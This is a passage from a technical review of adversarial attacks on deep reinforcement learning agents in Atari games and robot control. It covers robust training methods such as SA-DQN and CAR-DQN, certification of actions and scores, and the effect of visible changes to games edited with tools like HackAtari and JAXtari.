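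Zhang, Tan and colleagues measured the effect of fixed schedules. The table shows their results for one agent, R2-Dreamer, on four control tasks. Each figure is the average score over budgets from 0 to 0.12, as a fraction of the maximum. The attack chose images that lowered the agent's own estimate of its future reward:

| Images altered | Random noise | Attack on the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
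| All | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Second half | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Every second image | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Every fourth | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Every sixth | 0.96 | 0.94 |

An attack on every fourth image did about as much harm as random noise on every image. Perturbing only a few images is therefore not enough in itself, and the timing matters. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the greater harm from early attacks to the agent's memory, which carries errors forward after the attack has stopped. But a robot that falls over early also has less time left to earn rewards, even if its memory becomes accurate again, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

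### Differences between learning methods

Huang and colleagues gave their DQN, A3C and TRPO agents the same network design, so the design cannot explain why the DQNs were more fragile. The difference was clearest in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when they limited how much each pixel could change.

Sun and colleagues' tests of DQN and A2C mostly agree. These are averages over 1,000 games under the learned attack:

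| Game | DQN budget | None | Attack | A2C budget | None | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −21 | 0.0005 | 20 | −13 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 0 | 0.002 | 34,367 | 2,773 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 256 | 0.001 | 1,615 | 507 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 0 | 0.001 | 258 | 71 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,304 | 0.005 | 1,752 | 4 |

In the first four games, the DQN lost a larger share of its score than the A2C agent did, although the adversary had a smaller budget against it. The two agents can't be compared on Seaquest, because the A2C agent faced ten times the budget and was a much weaker player to begin with.

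One possible reason is that policy-gradient training keeps raising the probability of actions that turn out better than expected, which widens their lead over other actions. DQN training stops adjusting its estimates of the actions' values once they are accurate, even if they are nearly equal. None of these experiments tested that explanation. The advantage also disappears at larger budgets, where He and colleagues' attacks left DQN and PPO agents with similarly low scores.

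How an agent learns to represent images also matters. The four agents in *ARB4WM* were the same size and had the same amount of training, and differed mainly in how they learned to represent the scene. On ten robot-arm tasks, Dreamer-Pro averaged 0.63 under random noise, while the other three averaged between 0.87 and 0.93. Without perturbation, all four succeeded in at least 97% of attempts.

### Accurate on average, wrong nearby

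Li and colleagues proved that a value function can be accurate on average and still have a harmful perturbation near every state. In their example game, the agent's position s lies between −1 and 1, and the agent moves slightly left or right at each step. Moving right earns ks points and moving left earns −ks, where k is a positive constant. The best policy moves right when s is positive and left when s is negative, and the true action gap is larger than 2k|s|.

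In the proof, the learned values are the true values with narrow notches cut into them. With k = 1, γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01 for changes to s, the learned value of moving right has 200 notches on the positive side, spaced 0.005 apart. Each is 200 deep and 0.00000025 wide. The true values lie between 0 and 100, so inside a notch the agent wrongly prefers to move left. The negative side has the same notches in the value of moving left.

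The notches on each side have a total area of 200 × 200 × 0.00000025 = 0.01. Without an adversary, the agent chooses the wrong action in only 0.005% of states. But every state lies within 0.005 of a notch, so an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can always present a position inside one and make the agent choose the wrong action.

Lowering the average error further does not remove the problem, because narrower notches can meet any target above zero. The same is true of the average squared error or any higher power. Limiting the largest error does remove it. If no learned value is off by more than 0.01, the agent can choose wrongly only where the true gap is below 0.02, which means within 0.01 of the centre. The adversary can extend this zone by another 0.01 on each side, so only 2% of states are vulnerable instead of all of them. Some of these would remain vulnerable even with perfect values,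 because near the centre the adversary can make a positive position look negative.

The theorem shows that such a value function exists, but not that training produces one. The example has a one-dimensional state and two actions, and its notches are so steep that a network would need enormous weights to reproduce them.

In an Atari game, the same result may have a simpler cause. DQN training measures errors on screens that the game has drawn, which don't include screens with scattered one-level changes, so the training error doesn't show whether the agent's values are accurate on those altered screens. The wrong regions can therefore be wide, as long as they lie away from real screens. Kos and Song's map of a Pong agent's preferred actions has many small patches, which seems compatible with this explanation, but the map covers only the surroundings of a single frame.

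In Li and colleagues' experiments, checking the neighbourhood of each screen seems to have mattered more than concentrating on the single largest error in each batch. One variant of the training method they built on the theorem measured each error at the worst image within the budget but averaged these errors over the training examples. An agent trained this way still scored 20.7 in Pong and 1,316 in Bank Heist under PGD at 1/255.

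### How far games can be ranked

With input perturbations of 1/255, standard DQNs lose nearly all of their score in all four games Zhang and colleagues tested, so these scores can't be used to rank the games by how soon agents fail.

Smaller budgets leave room for differences, but the order of the games depends on the attack. This table shows the share of the unperturbed score that Sun and colleagues' standard DQNs kept. The budget was 0.0005 in Road Runner and Seaquest and 0.00075 in Alien and Tutankham:

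| Aim of the attack | Road Runner | Seaquest | Alien | Tutankham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the preferred action less likely | 37% | 36% | 50% | 13% |
| Cause the action with the lowest learned value | 12% | 61% | 58% | 39% |
| Change the action probabilities most | 78% | 54% | 54% | 57% |
| Lower the score of the whole game (learned) | 0% | 22% | 16% | 0% |

Under the second attack, the Road Runner agent looks far less robust than the Seaquest agent, but under the third it looks more robust. The learned attack is the best guide to robustness because it did the most damage in all four games, and an agent's robustness is limited by how it does under the strongest attack. Under the learned attack, the Road Runner agent fails sooner than the Seaquest agent, and the Tutankham agent fails sooner than the Alien agent.

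Results at different budgets can sometimes be compared too, because an adversary with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can. The Pong agent lost everything at 0.0002, while the Freeway agent still scored 9 at 0.0003, so the Pong agent was more fragile, at least under this attack. Similarly, the Boxing agent kept 19 points at 0.001, whereas the agents in Road Runner and Tutankham had already lost everything at lower budgets.

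Robustly trained agents produce a different order. Li and colleagues retrained agents with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, using PGD to find the altered images during training, and then attacked them at 1/255:

| Game | None | PGD | Attack on the preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,249 | 966 | 1,118 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 23.4 | 21.1 |
| Road Runner | 33,380 | 20,482 | 24,632 |

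The Pong agent lost nothing, although Pong was the game in which a standard DQN failed completely at the smallest budget. Pong may be easy to play with wide learned gaps once training penalises narrow ones. Road Runner had the largest percentage loss under PGD, and Freeway had the largest under the other attack. Under attack, the Freeway agent scored little more than it would have by holding the joystick in one position.

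A ranking therefore applies to particular trained agents, at a stated budget and under a stated attack. Showing that a game is itself fragile would require the same ranking across several learning methods and several independently trained agents per game, which the results above do not provide.

### Camera images with continuous actions

Atari games combine screen images with discrete actions, so attacks on them cannot show which of the two makes agents fragile. *ARB4WM* instead tests agents that receive 64 × 64 images and output continuous actions. Ten of its 20 tasks are robot-arm exercises from MetaWorld, and the other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes balancing, walking and reaching.

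All four agents belong to the Dreamer family of world models. They compress each image into an internal state, keep a memory of earlier states and learn to predict the next one. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked five targets inside this process, with one gradient step or ten:

- the agent's action distribution, by moving it away from the original one;
- the randomness of its actions, by increasing it;
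- its estimate of future reward, by lowering it;
- its internal state, by moving it away from the state for the true image;
- the agreement between the state it predicted and the state it inferred from the image.

The third attack did the most damage in 32 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, and the second in 28. The direction of the change mattered a great deal for R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent on average. Its average over all budgets in the Control Suite was 0.82 with random noise and 0.35 under the attack on its reward estimate. In MetaWorld, it was 0.87 with random noise and 0.47 under the attack that made its actions more random.

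Agents that take images as input can fail even when they don't choose from a list of discrete actions. Robots trained with standard PPO receive sensor readings and output torques, and they also fail under worst-case changes, so this kind of failure requires neither images nor discrete actions.

It is harder to say how much choosing from a list of actions makes agents fail sooner. The budgets in *ARB4WM* included 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, or about 10 to 31 brightness levels. R2-Dreamer kept a substantial part of its score over that range, while standard Atari DQNs lost nearly all of theirs at a budget of one level. R2-Dreamer's continuous actions may explain some of this gap, but the agents also differ in their memory and learning method, and the tasks differ in their images and scoring. A controlled comparison using the ALE's continuous joystick would remove most of these differences.

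## Training agents to withstand altered images, and proving that they do

### Practising on attacked images

One remedy is to train the agent on altered images. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir did this by attacking some of the frames during DQN training. Zhang and colleagues repeated this with half the frames under attack, then tested the trained agents with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. The agents scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 9 in Bank Heist and 14 in Road Runner. The standard DQN scored 56 in Bank Heist under attack, so the training made the agent perform worse under attack in that game. It also lowered scores on unaltered images, to 10.1 in Pong and 25.4 in Freeway.

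Researchers call this adversarial training, and it is a standard defence for image classifiers. It probably works less well in games because the agent produces its own training data. An altered photograph of a cat keeps its label, but a Pong agent that misses the ball because of an altered image fills its memory with lost points and learns little about good play. Adversarial training also worked poorly for simulated robots. In Hopper, a PPO agent that was attacked on half its training steps scored 174 without perturbation, compared with 3,168 for the standard agent.

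### A best policy may not exist

Zhang and colleagues therefore started from their theoretical bound, described earlier, which limits an agent's loss according to how far an altered observation can change its action probabilities. The bound gives a reason to penalise such changes during training, but it does not identify the best policy.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy in every state. With an adversary, this can fail, as the toy game with three states demonstrates. Leaving earns a point in the first state, staying earns one in the other two, and the adversary can present any state as any other. These are the values under the strongest adversary:

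| Policy | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always leave | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Any other deterministic policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper's list of transitions contradicts these values in two places, evidently through a slip.)

The last row covers the six policies that stay after some observations and leave after others. The adversary can always show such an agent an observation that triggers the wrong move. No deterministic policy matches the coin in all three states, because "always stay" does worse than the coin in the first state and "always leave" does worse in all three.

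A policy that was best in every state would have to earn 100 from the second and third states and at least 50 from the first. To earn 100, it must always stay, even when the adversary shows it the first state. But then it also stays when it is actually in the first state, and earns nothing there. So no policy that depends only on the current observation can be best in every state.

Which policy is better therefore depends on where the game starts. If all three starting states are equally likely, "always stay" earns 66.7 on average and flipping a coin earns 50. If the game always starts in the first state, flipping a coin is better. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of the best policy, or for policies that use past observations.

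Li and colleagues reply that this conflict is rare in complex tasks. They assume that no perturbation within the budget changes which actions are truly best, though this assumption has a weak point in Pong, as discussed earlier. If the assumption holds, the best policy for the ordinary game is also the best policy under attack. The action it chooses from the altered image is as good as the one it would choose from the true image, so the attack does not reduce its reward, and no policy can earn more under attack than the best policy earns without one.

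The two results are compatible because the adversary in the toy game can make a state where leaving is best look like one where staying is best, which Li and colleagues' assumption rules out. Atari screens altered by one brightness level are probably closer to Li and colleagues' case, since the picture still contains the information the agent needs. Where their assumption holds, a policy can be robust without losing points, although a training method still has to find it.

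### A penalty on narrow leads

Zhang and colleagues' method for discrete actions is SA-DQN, short for state-adversarial DQN. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training error:

R = Σ over s of max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action that the network prefers for the true image s, and c is a small positive constant. The training program calculates the penalty in three steps:

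1. It finds a*, for example "up".
2. It looks within the budget for the altered image ŝ on which another action comes closest to overtaking "up", or overtakes it by the most.
3. It adjusts the weights to widen the lead of "up" on that image, unless the lead is already at least c.

Suppose c is 0.1 and the worst image gives "up" a value of 0.52 and "down" 0.48. "Up" leads by 0.04, so the penalty pushes the two values apart. Once the lead exceeds 0.1, the penalty is constant and no longer affects the weights.

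The penalty protects the action the network ranks highest, whether or not it is a good one. Only the ordinary training error teaches the agent which actions earn points. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million frames, raised the budget gradually from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million, and kept it there for the last 500,000. This gradual increase in difficulty is a simple form of curriculum training.

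Robots don't choose from a list of actions, so for them the penalty measures how far an altered observation can move the centre of the bell curve from which the PPO agent draws its actions, relative to the curve's spread. On Humanoid, the agent trained with this penalty scored 6,401 points without an attack and 4,690 under the most damaging of five attacks, while the standard agent's score fell from 5,271 to 884. The penalty helped less on Hopper, where it raised the score under attack from 734 to 1,224.

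### Searching for the worst image, or bounding it

Step 2 of the penalty requires the worst image in the ball, which nobody can find exactly. PGD finds a bad image but may miss a worse one, so the penalty can be too small. The alternative is to calculate a limit that no image in the ball can exceed, and to reduce that limit during training.

The simplest way to do this is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, the two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.2, and each may change by 0.01. The result is 0.4 for the true image, and it can move by at most (2 + 3) × 0.01 = 0.05, so it lies between 0.35 and 0.45. The next layer uses these ranges as its inputs, and so on up to the action values. For a whole layer with weights W and offsets b, inputs in the range m ± r give outputs in the range

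(Wm + b) ± |W|r

where |W| contains the weights without their signs. The usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is applied to both ends of each range.

The ranges are valid but often too wide, because the method ignores how the units depend on one another. If two units both equal x, and x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges, so it puts the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. Over several layers, the extra width can make the final ranges useless unless training has kept them narrow.

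Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a calculation that runs backwards through the network and gives tighter bounds. On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for a standard DQN, about 40 hours for SA-DQN with a search for the worst image, and about 50 hours for SA-DQN with bounds.

### Four other ways to train a robust DQN

RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses these ranges. Li and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the overlap between the range of possible values for the current action and the ranges for the other actions. If "up" lies between 0.48 and 0.56 and "down" between 0.45 and 0.51, the ranges overlap by 0.03. An altered image might reverse the agent's choice while the ranges overlap, but not once they are separate.

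WocaR, by Liang and colleagues (2022), estimates a worst-case value, which includes what happens after the agent has been misled, and combines it with the ordinary training target. Suppose an adversary can make the agent choose either of two actions. If their values are 0.90 and 0.88, the confusion hardly matters, but if they are 0.90 and 0.20, it is a serious risk. SA-DQN's penalty does not account for this difference in lost value.

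SortRL, by Nie and colleagues (2023), protects the agent by using a network whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If no action value can change by more than L times the largest pixel change, ε, then one action's lead over another can shrink by at most 2Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 1/255, the altered image cannot change the agent's choice if the best action leads every other by more than 0.008. Training does not require a search for images that mislead the agent.

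Li and colleagues' own method is CAR-DQN, for "consistent adversarial robust". It has no separate penalty and instead changes the ordinary training error. For each remembered step i, with image sᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ and next image s′ᵢ, the error is

eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of Q̄(s′ᵢ, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |

where Q̄ is the slowly updated copy of the network. Suppose the target is 0.50 and the network estimates 0.49 for the true image but 0.30 for the worst altered one. An ordinary DQN has an error of 0.01 to correct, while CAR-DQN has an error of 0.20. The values on altered images therefore have to be right as well, not merely keep the same order.

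The method gives larger errors more weight because the earlier theorem on average errors suggests that the largest error is the one that matters. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ), where eᵢ is its error. With λ = 1, errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 receive weights of 11%, 16% and 73%. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error counts, and as λ approaches infinity, all errors count equally.

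In Road Runner under PGD attack, Li and colleagues' agent scored 24,540 when trained on only the largest error in each batch (λ = 0), 36,760 when all errors had equal weight, and 48,230 with the compromise they chose (λ = 1). Training on only the largest error wastes most of the examples, and the agent plays worse even without an adversary.

### Scores at 1/255

The table gives average scores without perturbation and under PGD, separated by a slash. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last two from Li and colleagues. "Search" and "bounds" refer to how the training program dealt with the worst image. The first row shows an older method by Fischer and colleagues (2019), in which a second network learns to copy a trained DQN's actions and to choose the same actions when images are altered. Its agents faced four steps of PGD, and all the others faced ten.

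| Method | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust imitation | 19.7 / 18.1 | 32.9 / 32.5 | 239 / 191 | 12,107 / 5,753 |
| SA-DQN, search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 34,032 / 20,402 |
| SA-DQN, bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| CAR-DQN, search | 21.0 / 21.0 | 34.0 / 33.7 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 49,700 / 43,286 |
| CAR-DQN, bounds | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

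Standard DQNs lost nearly all of their score in the same test, so all of these methods help a great deal. Zhang and colleagues also ran a 50-step PGD attack on the SA-DQN agents trained with bounds, and the agents' scores did not fall further.

Pong no longer separates the better methods because they all reach the maximum score, and Bank Heist barely separates them. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, RADIAL scored 1,342 on Bank Heist under PGD, WocaR 1,312 and CAR-DQN 1,348. The six-point difference between RADIAL and CAR-DQN is about as large as its statistical uncertainty.

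The clearest evidence for CAR-DQN comes from Road Runner. When training used a search, CAR-DQN scored more than twice as much under attack as SA-DQN. Its lead was smaller when training used bounds. Li and colleagues retrained SA-DQN and measured a score of 44,960 under PGD, which is 3,270 points below CAR-DQN, with a standard error of about 2,000 for the difference. That error reflects variation between games played by trained agents, not variation between training runs.

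The two teams' rows also differ in training length. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames in total. Li and colleagues started all their agents from Zhang and colleagues' standard DQN and trained them for another 4.5 million frames. This difference may explain part of CAR-DQN's high scores without perturbation.

Li and colleagues argue that playing well and being robust are aligned goals, and most of their scores fit that view. The version of CAR-DQN that uses bounds loses less than 3% of its score under PGD in every game. But the version that uses a search still loses 13% in Road Runner, so an agent can learn to play well and remain partly vulnerable.

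In Freeway, SA-DQN with bounds scored exactly 30 in each of 50 games, with and without the attack, while the standard agent averaged 34. An agent that makes four fewer crossings but always gets the same score may be following a nearly fixed routine. A test with sticky actions would show how much it depends on such a routine.

### Certified actions

Bounds can settle for a single decision what a failed attack leaves open. The program calculates an upper limit u for each alternative action a, such that

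Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ u for every ŝ in B(s)

If u is below zero for every alternative, no permitted perturbation can change the action, and the action is certified. The action certification rate is the share of decisions in the test games that have such a proof. These are the rates at 1/255 for agents trained with bounds:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
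| SA-DQN (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 47.5% |
| SA-DQN (Li and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| CAR-DQN (Li and colleagues) | 98.5% | 98.1% | 96.9% | 94.7% |

Li and colleagues also report rates of 89.8% in Pong and 98.2% in Bank Heist for RADIAL, and 97.9% and 98.7% for WocaR. The two SA-DQN rates in Road Runner come from separately trained agents, so the rate depends on the training run and its length as well as the method.

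A low certification rate does not prove that an agent is fragile. The SA-DQN and CAR-DQN agents trained with a search had certification rates of 0% in Pong, yet both scored 21 under PGD. Either the bounds are too wide for these networks or the attacks missed a weakness, and the available results don't show which.

An agent with a high certification rate can still play badly. A program that ignored the screen would reach 100% whatever its score, so certification rates are informative only alongside scores.

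### Why certified actions seldom certify a score

If every action in a game is certified, the score is too. The first action is the same with and without the perturbation, so the next state is the same, so the second action is the same, and so on. This assumes that the starting state and any random events in the game are the same in both cases.

A single uncertified action breaks the chain. The agent might choose differently there, and the game would continue through states that the test never reached. To find the lowest possible score, the experimenter would have to try every action that the adversary could cause, then every action it could cause after that. With n uncertified decisions and m possible actions at each, this takes mⁿ games. (The paper prints nᵐ, which has the two numbers the wrong way round.)

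In a game of 1,000 decisions, 16 would lack a proof at Zhang and colleagues' rate for Bank Heist. With two possible actions for each of those 16, there are 65,536 games to play. At the rate for Road Runner, 525 decisions would lack a proof, and the number of games has 159 digits. Both counts are too low, because each new branch may contain more decisions that lack a proof.

Pong and Freeway reached 100%, so Zhang and colleagues could certify the scores of the test games in both. They point out that the certification does not cover every possible start. A proof for 50 games does not apply to a 51st that begins differently or in which sticky actions delay a different move.

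Guarantees are harder still to prove for continuous actions. An altered observation nearly always changes a torque slightly, so the program can only prove that the change stays below some limit. To guarantee a score, it would also have to calculate how every permitted change in torque affects the robot's movement and rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem open.

### Certifying the average score with random noise

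Policy smoothing, a defence by Kumar and colleagues, certifies an average score directly. At every step, the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its observation. The noise partly hides an adversary's much smaller perturbation, which can then change the probability of a given outcome only by a limited amount.

The experimenter first runs many games with the noise but without an adversary. The program uses the results to calculate a lower limit p for the probability that the agent scores at least C. With 10,000 games and 95% confidence, p is about 1.4 percentage points below the share of games in which the agent reached C, so an agent that did so in 91.4% of games has p = 90%.

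Now let the adversary add perturbations δ₀, δ₁, … whose combined size over the whole game is at most τ:

√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + …) ≤ τ

The agent then still scores at least C with a probability of no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. At p = 0.9, this gives 0.61 for τ = σ and 0.24 for τ = 2σ. Proving the formula is harder for games than for single images, because an adversary can adapt to how earlier noise has affected play. The proof handles this by constructing a specially structured adversary for comparison.

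The average score follows by adding up the probabilities of reaching each level. In a short game of Freeway with at most four crossings, they might look like this:

| Score | Lower limit without an adversary | Certified at τ = σ |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| At least 2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| At least 3 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Average score (sum) | 3.04 | 2.15 |

No adversary within the budget can push the average below 2.15. The calculation treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size or design. But the guarantee holds only at the chosen confidence level, and only for the agent with noise, which usually plays worse than the same agent without it. The guarantee covers the average, so individual games can end lower.

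The budget τ limits an attacker much more tightly than the 1/255 in the earlier tests. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 picture by one brightness level gives a Euclidean norm of 84 levels, so a budget of 102 levels for the whole game covers only one and a half such pictures. Spread evenly over 250 pictures, it allows a change of less than a tenth of a level per pixel, whereas PGD at 1/255 may alter every pixel of every picture by a full level. Policy smoothing proves more about the score than certified actions do, but against a far weaker adversary.

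### Training for a larger certified score

Agents for policy smoothing usually train with the same noise they will face in testing. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) argue in *CAMP in the Odyssey* that this training does not directly optimize for a high certified score. Their method, Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP) training, widens the preferred action's lead over the other actions on noisy images.

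The reason lies in a formula for a single decision. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average values of the best and second-best actions under noise, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best action stays on top for every perturbation with

‖δ‖ ≤ (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

With σ = 0.1, values of 0.8 and 0.6 tolerate a perturbation of size 0.03. Values of 0.9 and 0.5 tolerate 0.06.

CAMP's extra loss is max{0, η − [Q(a₁) − Q(a₂)]}, which falls to zero once the lead, Q(a₁) − Q(a₂), reaches a target η. The loss resembles SA-DQN's penalty but is computed on randomly noisy images rather than on the worst image in a ball. Adding it to ordinary DQN training made the network overestimate its action values, so CAMP uses two networks. A reference network learns to play in the usual way, with noise. The main network learns to copy its action preferences and is also trained with the extra loss.

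Wang and colleagues tested CAMP on pole balancing, simulated motorway driving and three Atari games, using 10,000 games for each certificate. In one version of pole balancing, CAMP doubled the certified score for some budgets. It also beat training with noise alone in Freeway, Bank Heist and a one-point version of Pong, though they call these gains more subtle. The Atari gains stood out at budgets of up to 102 brightness levels for a whole game. CAMP roughly doubled training time in Pong and Freeway, to 28 and 30 hours on a fast graphics card.

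The agents scored higher under actual attacks than their certificates guaranteed. A certificate covers the worst adversary the theory allows, while these attacks began using their budget at the first step instead of saving it for the moments that mattered most. The true worst-case average therefore lies between the certified score and the score under attack.

### How far the results reach

The evidence for robust DQNs comes from a small, familiar set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose Pong, Freeway, Bank Heist and Road Runner in 2020. Li and colleagues extended their method to PPO agents on simulated robots in 2025, but still tested the DQN version on the same four games.

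Researchers also tuned the methods on the same games they report results for. Zhang and colleagues tried three strengths for SA-DQN's penalty, lowered the learning rate for Bank Heist and updated the second network less often in Road Runner. These are ordinary steps, but without separate test games like those the ALE's creators used, the results don't show how well SA-DQN or CAR-DQN would do on a fifth game.

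Some of this work also makes the task easier by giving agents one picture at a time and fewer actions. Results from Sun and colleagues' harder version of Bank Heist suggest that robust agents lose more without these simplifications. CAMP's agents had all 18 actions in Bank Heist, though its certificates cover a different kind of budget.

All the scores in the table come from agents trained and attacked at 1/255. SA-DQN's penalty stops as soon as the preferred action has a sufficient lead within that budget, so nothing in the training protects the agent at 2/255. A certificate for 1/255 also covers only that budget, so an agent with 100% certified actions could still lose every point at a slightly larger one.

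Robust training may also move a weakness rather than remove it. In 2021, Korkmaz compared the spatial frequencies of the smallest perturbations that mislead standard and robustly trained Atari agents. High frequencies are fine patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel, and low frequencies are gradual changes across large parts of the picture. The perturbations that misled the robustly trained agents were more concentrated in the low frequencies.

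A certificate still holds despite this finding, because it covers every pattern within the budget, fine or gradual. The finding matters for larger changes, and many changes that people would expect an agent to handle, such as a brighter screen, are large and gradual. Li and colleagues acknowledge Korkmaz's later result that robustly trained agents remain sensitive to changes chosen without knowledge of the policy. In their own comparison, they measure robustness only with two gradient-based attacks and the certification rate, so they do not test whether CAR-DQN avoids this problem.

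## Changes a human player would ignore: brightness, colours, objects and rules

A limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel excludes almost every change to the screen that a person could describe. Brightening the picture by ten levels changes each pixel by ten times the limit. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel can change some pixels far more. If the ball in Pong is 150 levels brighter than the background, the pixels along its front and back edges change by 150 levels. A person would play on as before in both cases.

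Raising ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, doesn't solve the problem. ε would have to be at least 150/255 to include the one-pixel shift, but at half that size an adversary can already make the ball disappear by brightening the background by 75 levels and darkening the ball by 75. The largest change to any single pixel is therefore a poor measure of whether the game still looks the same to a player.

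### Six changes to the picture

The visible changes that Korkmaz tested were of six kinds:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value x becomes αx + β.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of the 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels around it.
- Rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees.
- A shift of up to two pixels in each direction.
- A change of perspective that moves the corners by up to three pixels.
- Artefacts like those from JPEG compression.

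She chose the settings separately for each of five games and compared the results with a worst-case attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action. The table shows how much of its score a standard DQN lost, as a share of the distance between its normal score and the lowest possible one:

| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
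|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case attack | 98% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| Blur | 98% | 64% | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| Rotation | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% | 58% |
| Shift | 99% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| Perspective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% | 62% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 58% |

Most of the simple changes did about as much harm as the attack, and in James Bond all of them did more harm. In Bank Heist, the agent scored 13 points after a shift of one pixel in each direction.

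Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible, but she measured them with LPIPS rather than testing human viewers. LPIPS runs the original and altered pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations, with 0 meaning no difference. In Pong, the change of perspective scored 0.014 and the blur 0.035, compared with 0.613 for the worst-case attack. In Bank Heist, however, the blur scored 0.167 and the attack only 0.066.

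A person would easily notice some of the brightness changes, including the one for Pong described earlier. In River Raid, the formula 2.4x − 275 gives a negative number for every pixel below level 115. If the program sets negative values to zero, all those pixels turn black, and any dark objects among them vanish. A person might then fail too. The small rotations and shifts are better evidence, because they leave nearly everything on the screen.

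### Robustly trained agents under the same changes

Korkmaz also tested agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL, two of the methods that protect against changes within a per-pixel limit. With the settings from the table, they did little better than standard agents in Bank Heist and Pong. Every change except blur lowered their scores by at least 88%. With blur, the SA-DQN agent lost almost nothing in Bank Heist and 81% in Pong, while the standard agent lost 98% and 100%. SA-DQN may have coped better with blur because it trains an agent to ignore small changes in fine detail, and the median filter that produces the blur mostly removes fine detail.

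These results do not show that robust training makes agents more fragile. Korkmaz bases that claim on a second experiment, in which she varied the strength of each change. When she raised the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels, the robustly trained agent failed almost completely, while the standard agent lost hardly anything. Even the weakest of these changes is three times the largest change SA-DQN normally trains for. Korkmaz attributes the failure to training that targets only fine patterns. This explanation fits her 2021 finding on gradual patterns, but she did not test it by training agents on gradual changes.

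### When the best action stays the same

Changing only how a game looks does not change the best action in each state, but changing the game itself can. An agent that plays perfectly by the old rules may then score badly because it has not adapted, which is a different failing from a lack of robustness. Only changes that preserve the best action test robustness in the strict sense.

| Change | Is the old best action still best? |
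|---|---|
| Brighter or shifted picture | Yes, if no object disappears |
| Black cars in Freeway | Yes |
| Opponent in Pong stands still while the ball approaches the agent | Yes for catching the ball, but the best return may differ |
| Shields in Space Invaders moved by three pixels | Usually, except near the edges of a shield |
| All cars in Freeway at a standstill | Not always, because waiting for a gap is pointless |
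| Another maze in Ms. Pac-Man | Often not |
| A penalty for punching monkeys in Kangaroo | Often not, because the rewards differ |

### Editing a game through its memory, or rewriting it

Because the source code of the Atari games is not public, *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by editing the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colours, and writing 0 into all of them turns every car black. Other cells control the cars' movement, so the same method can stop the cars or make them all drive at one speed.

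Finding the right memory cell to change takes some investigation. Pong, for example, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50. The game overwrites cell 50 at the next step without using its value, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle. HackAtari started with 50 variants of 16 games and had more than 224 variants of 33 games a year later.

HackAtari cannot move the ladders in Kangaroo because the cartridge's program fixes their positions. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote 45 games from scratch in Python, using JAX, a library for fast calculation on graphics processors. In their version of Kangaroo, a researcher can mirror the ladders, replace them with ropes, turn coconuts into fireballs or deduct points for punching monkeys.

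The JAXtari paper warns that small differences in timing or collisions may remain between a rewritten game and the original, so agents trained on one version can't be used directly on the other. Researchers therefore have to train new agents on the rewritten games before they can test any modification.

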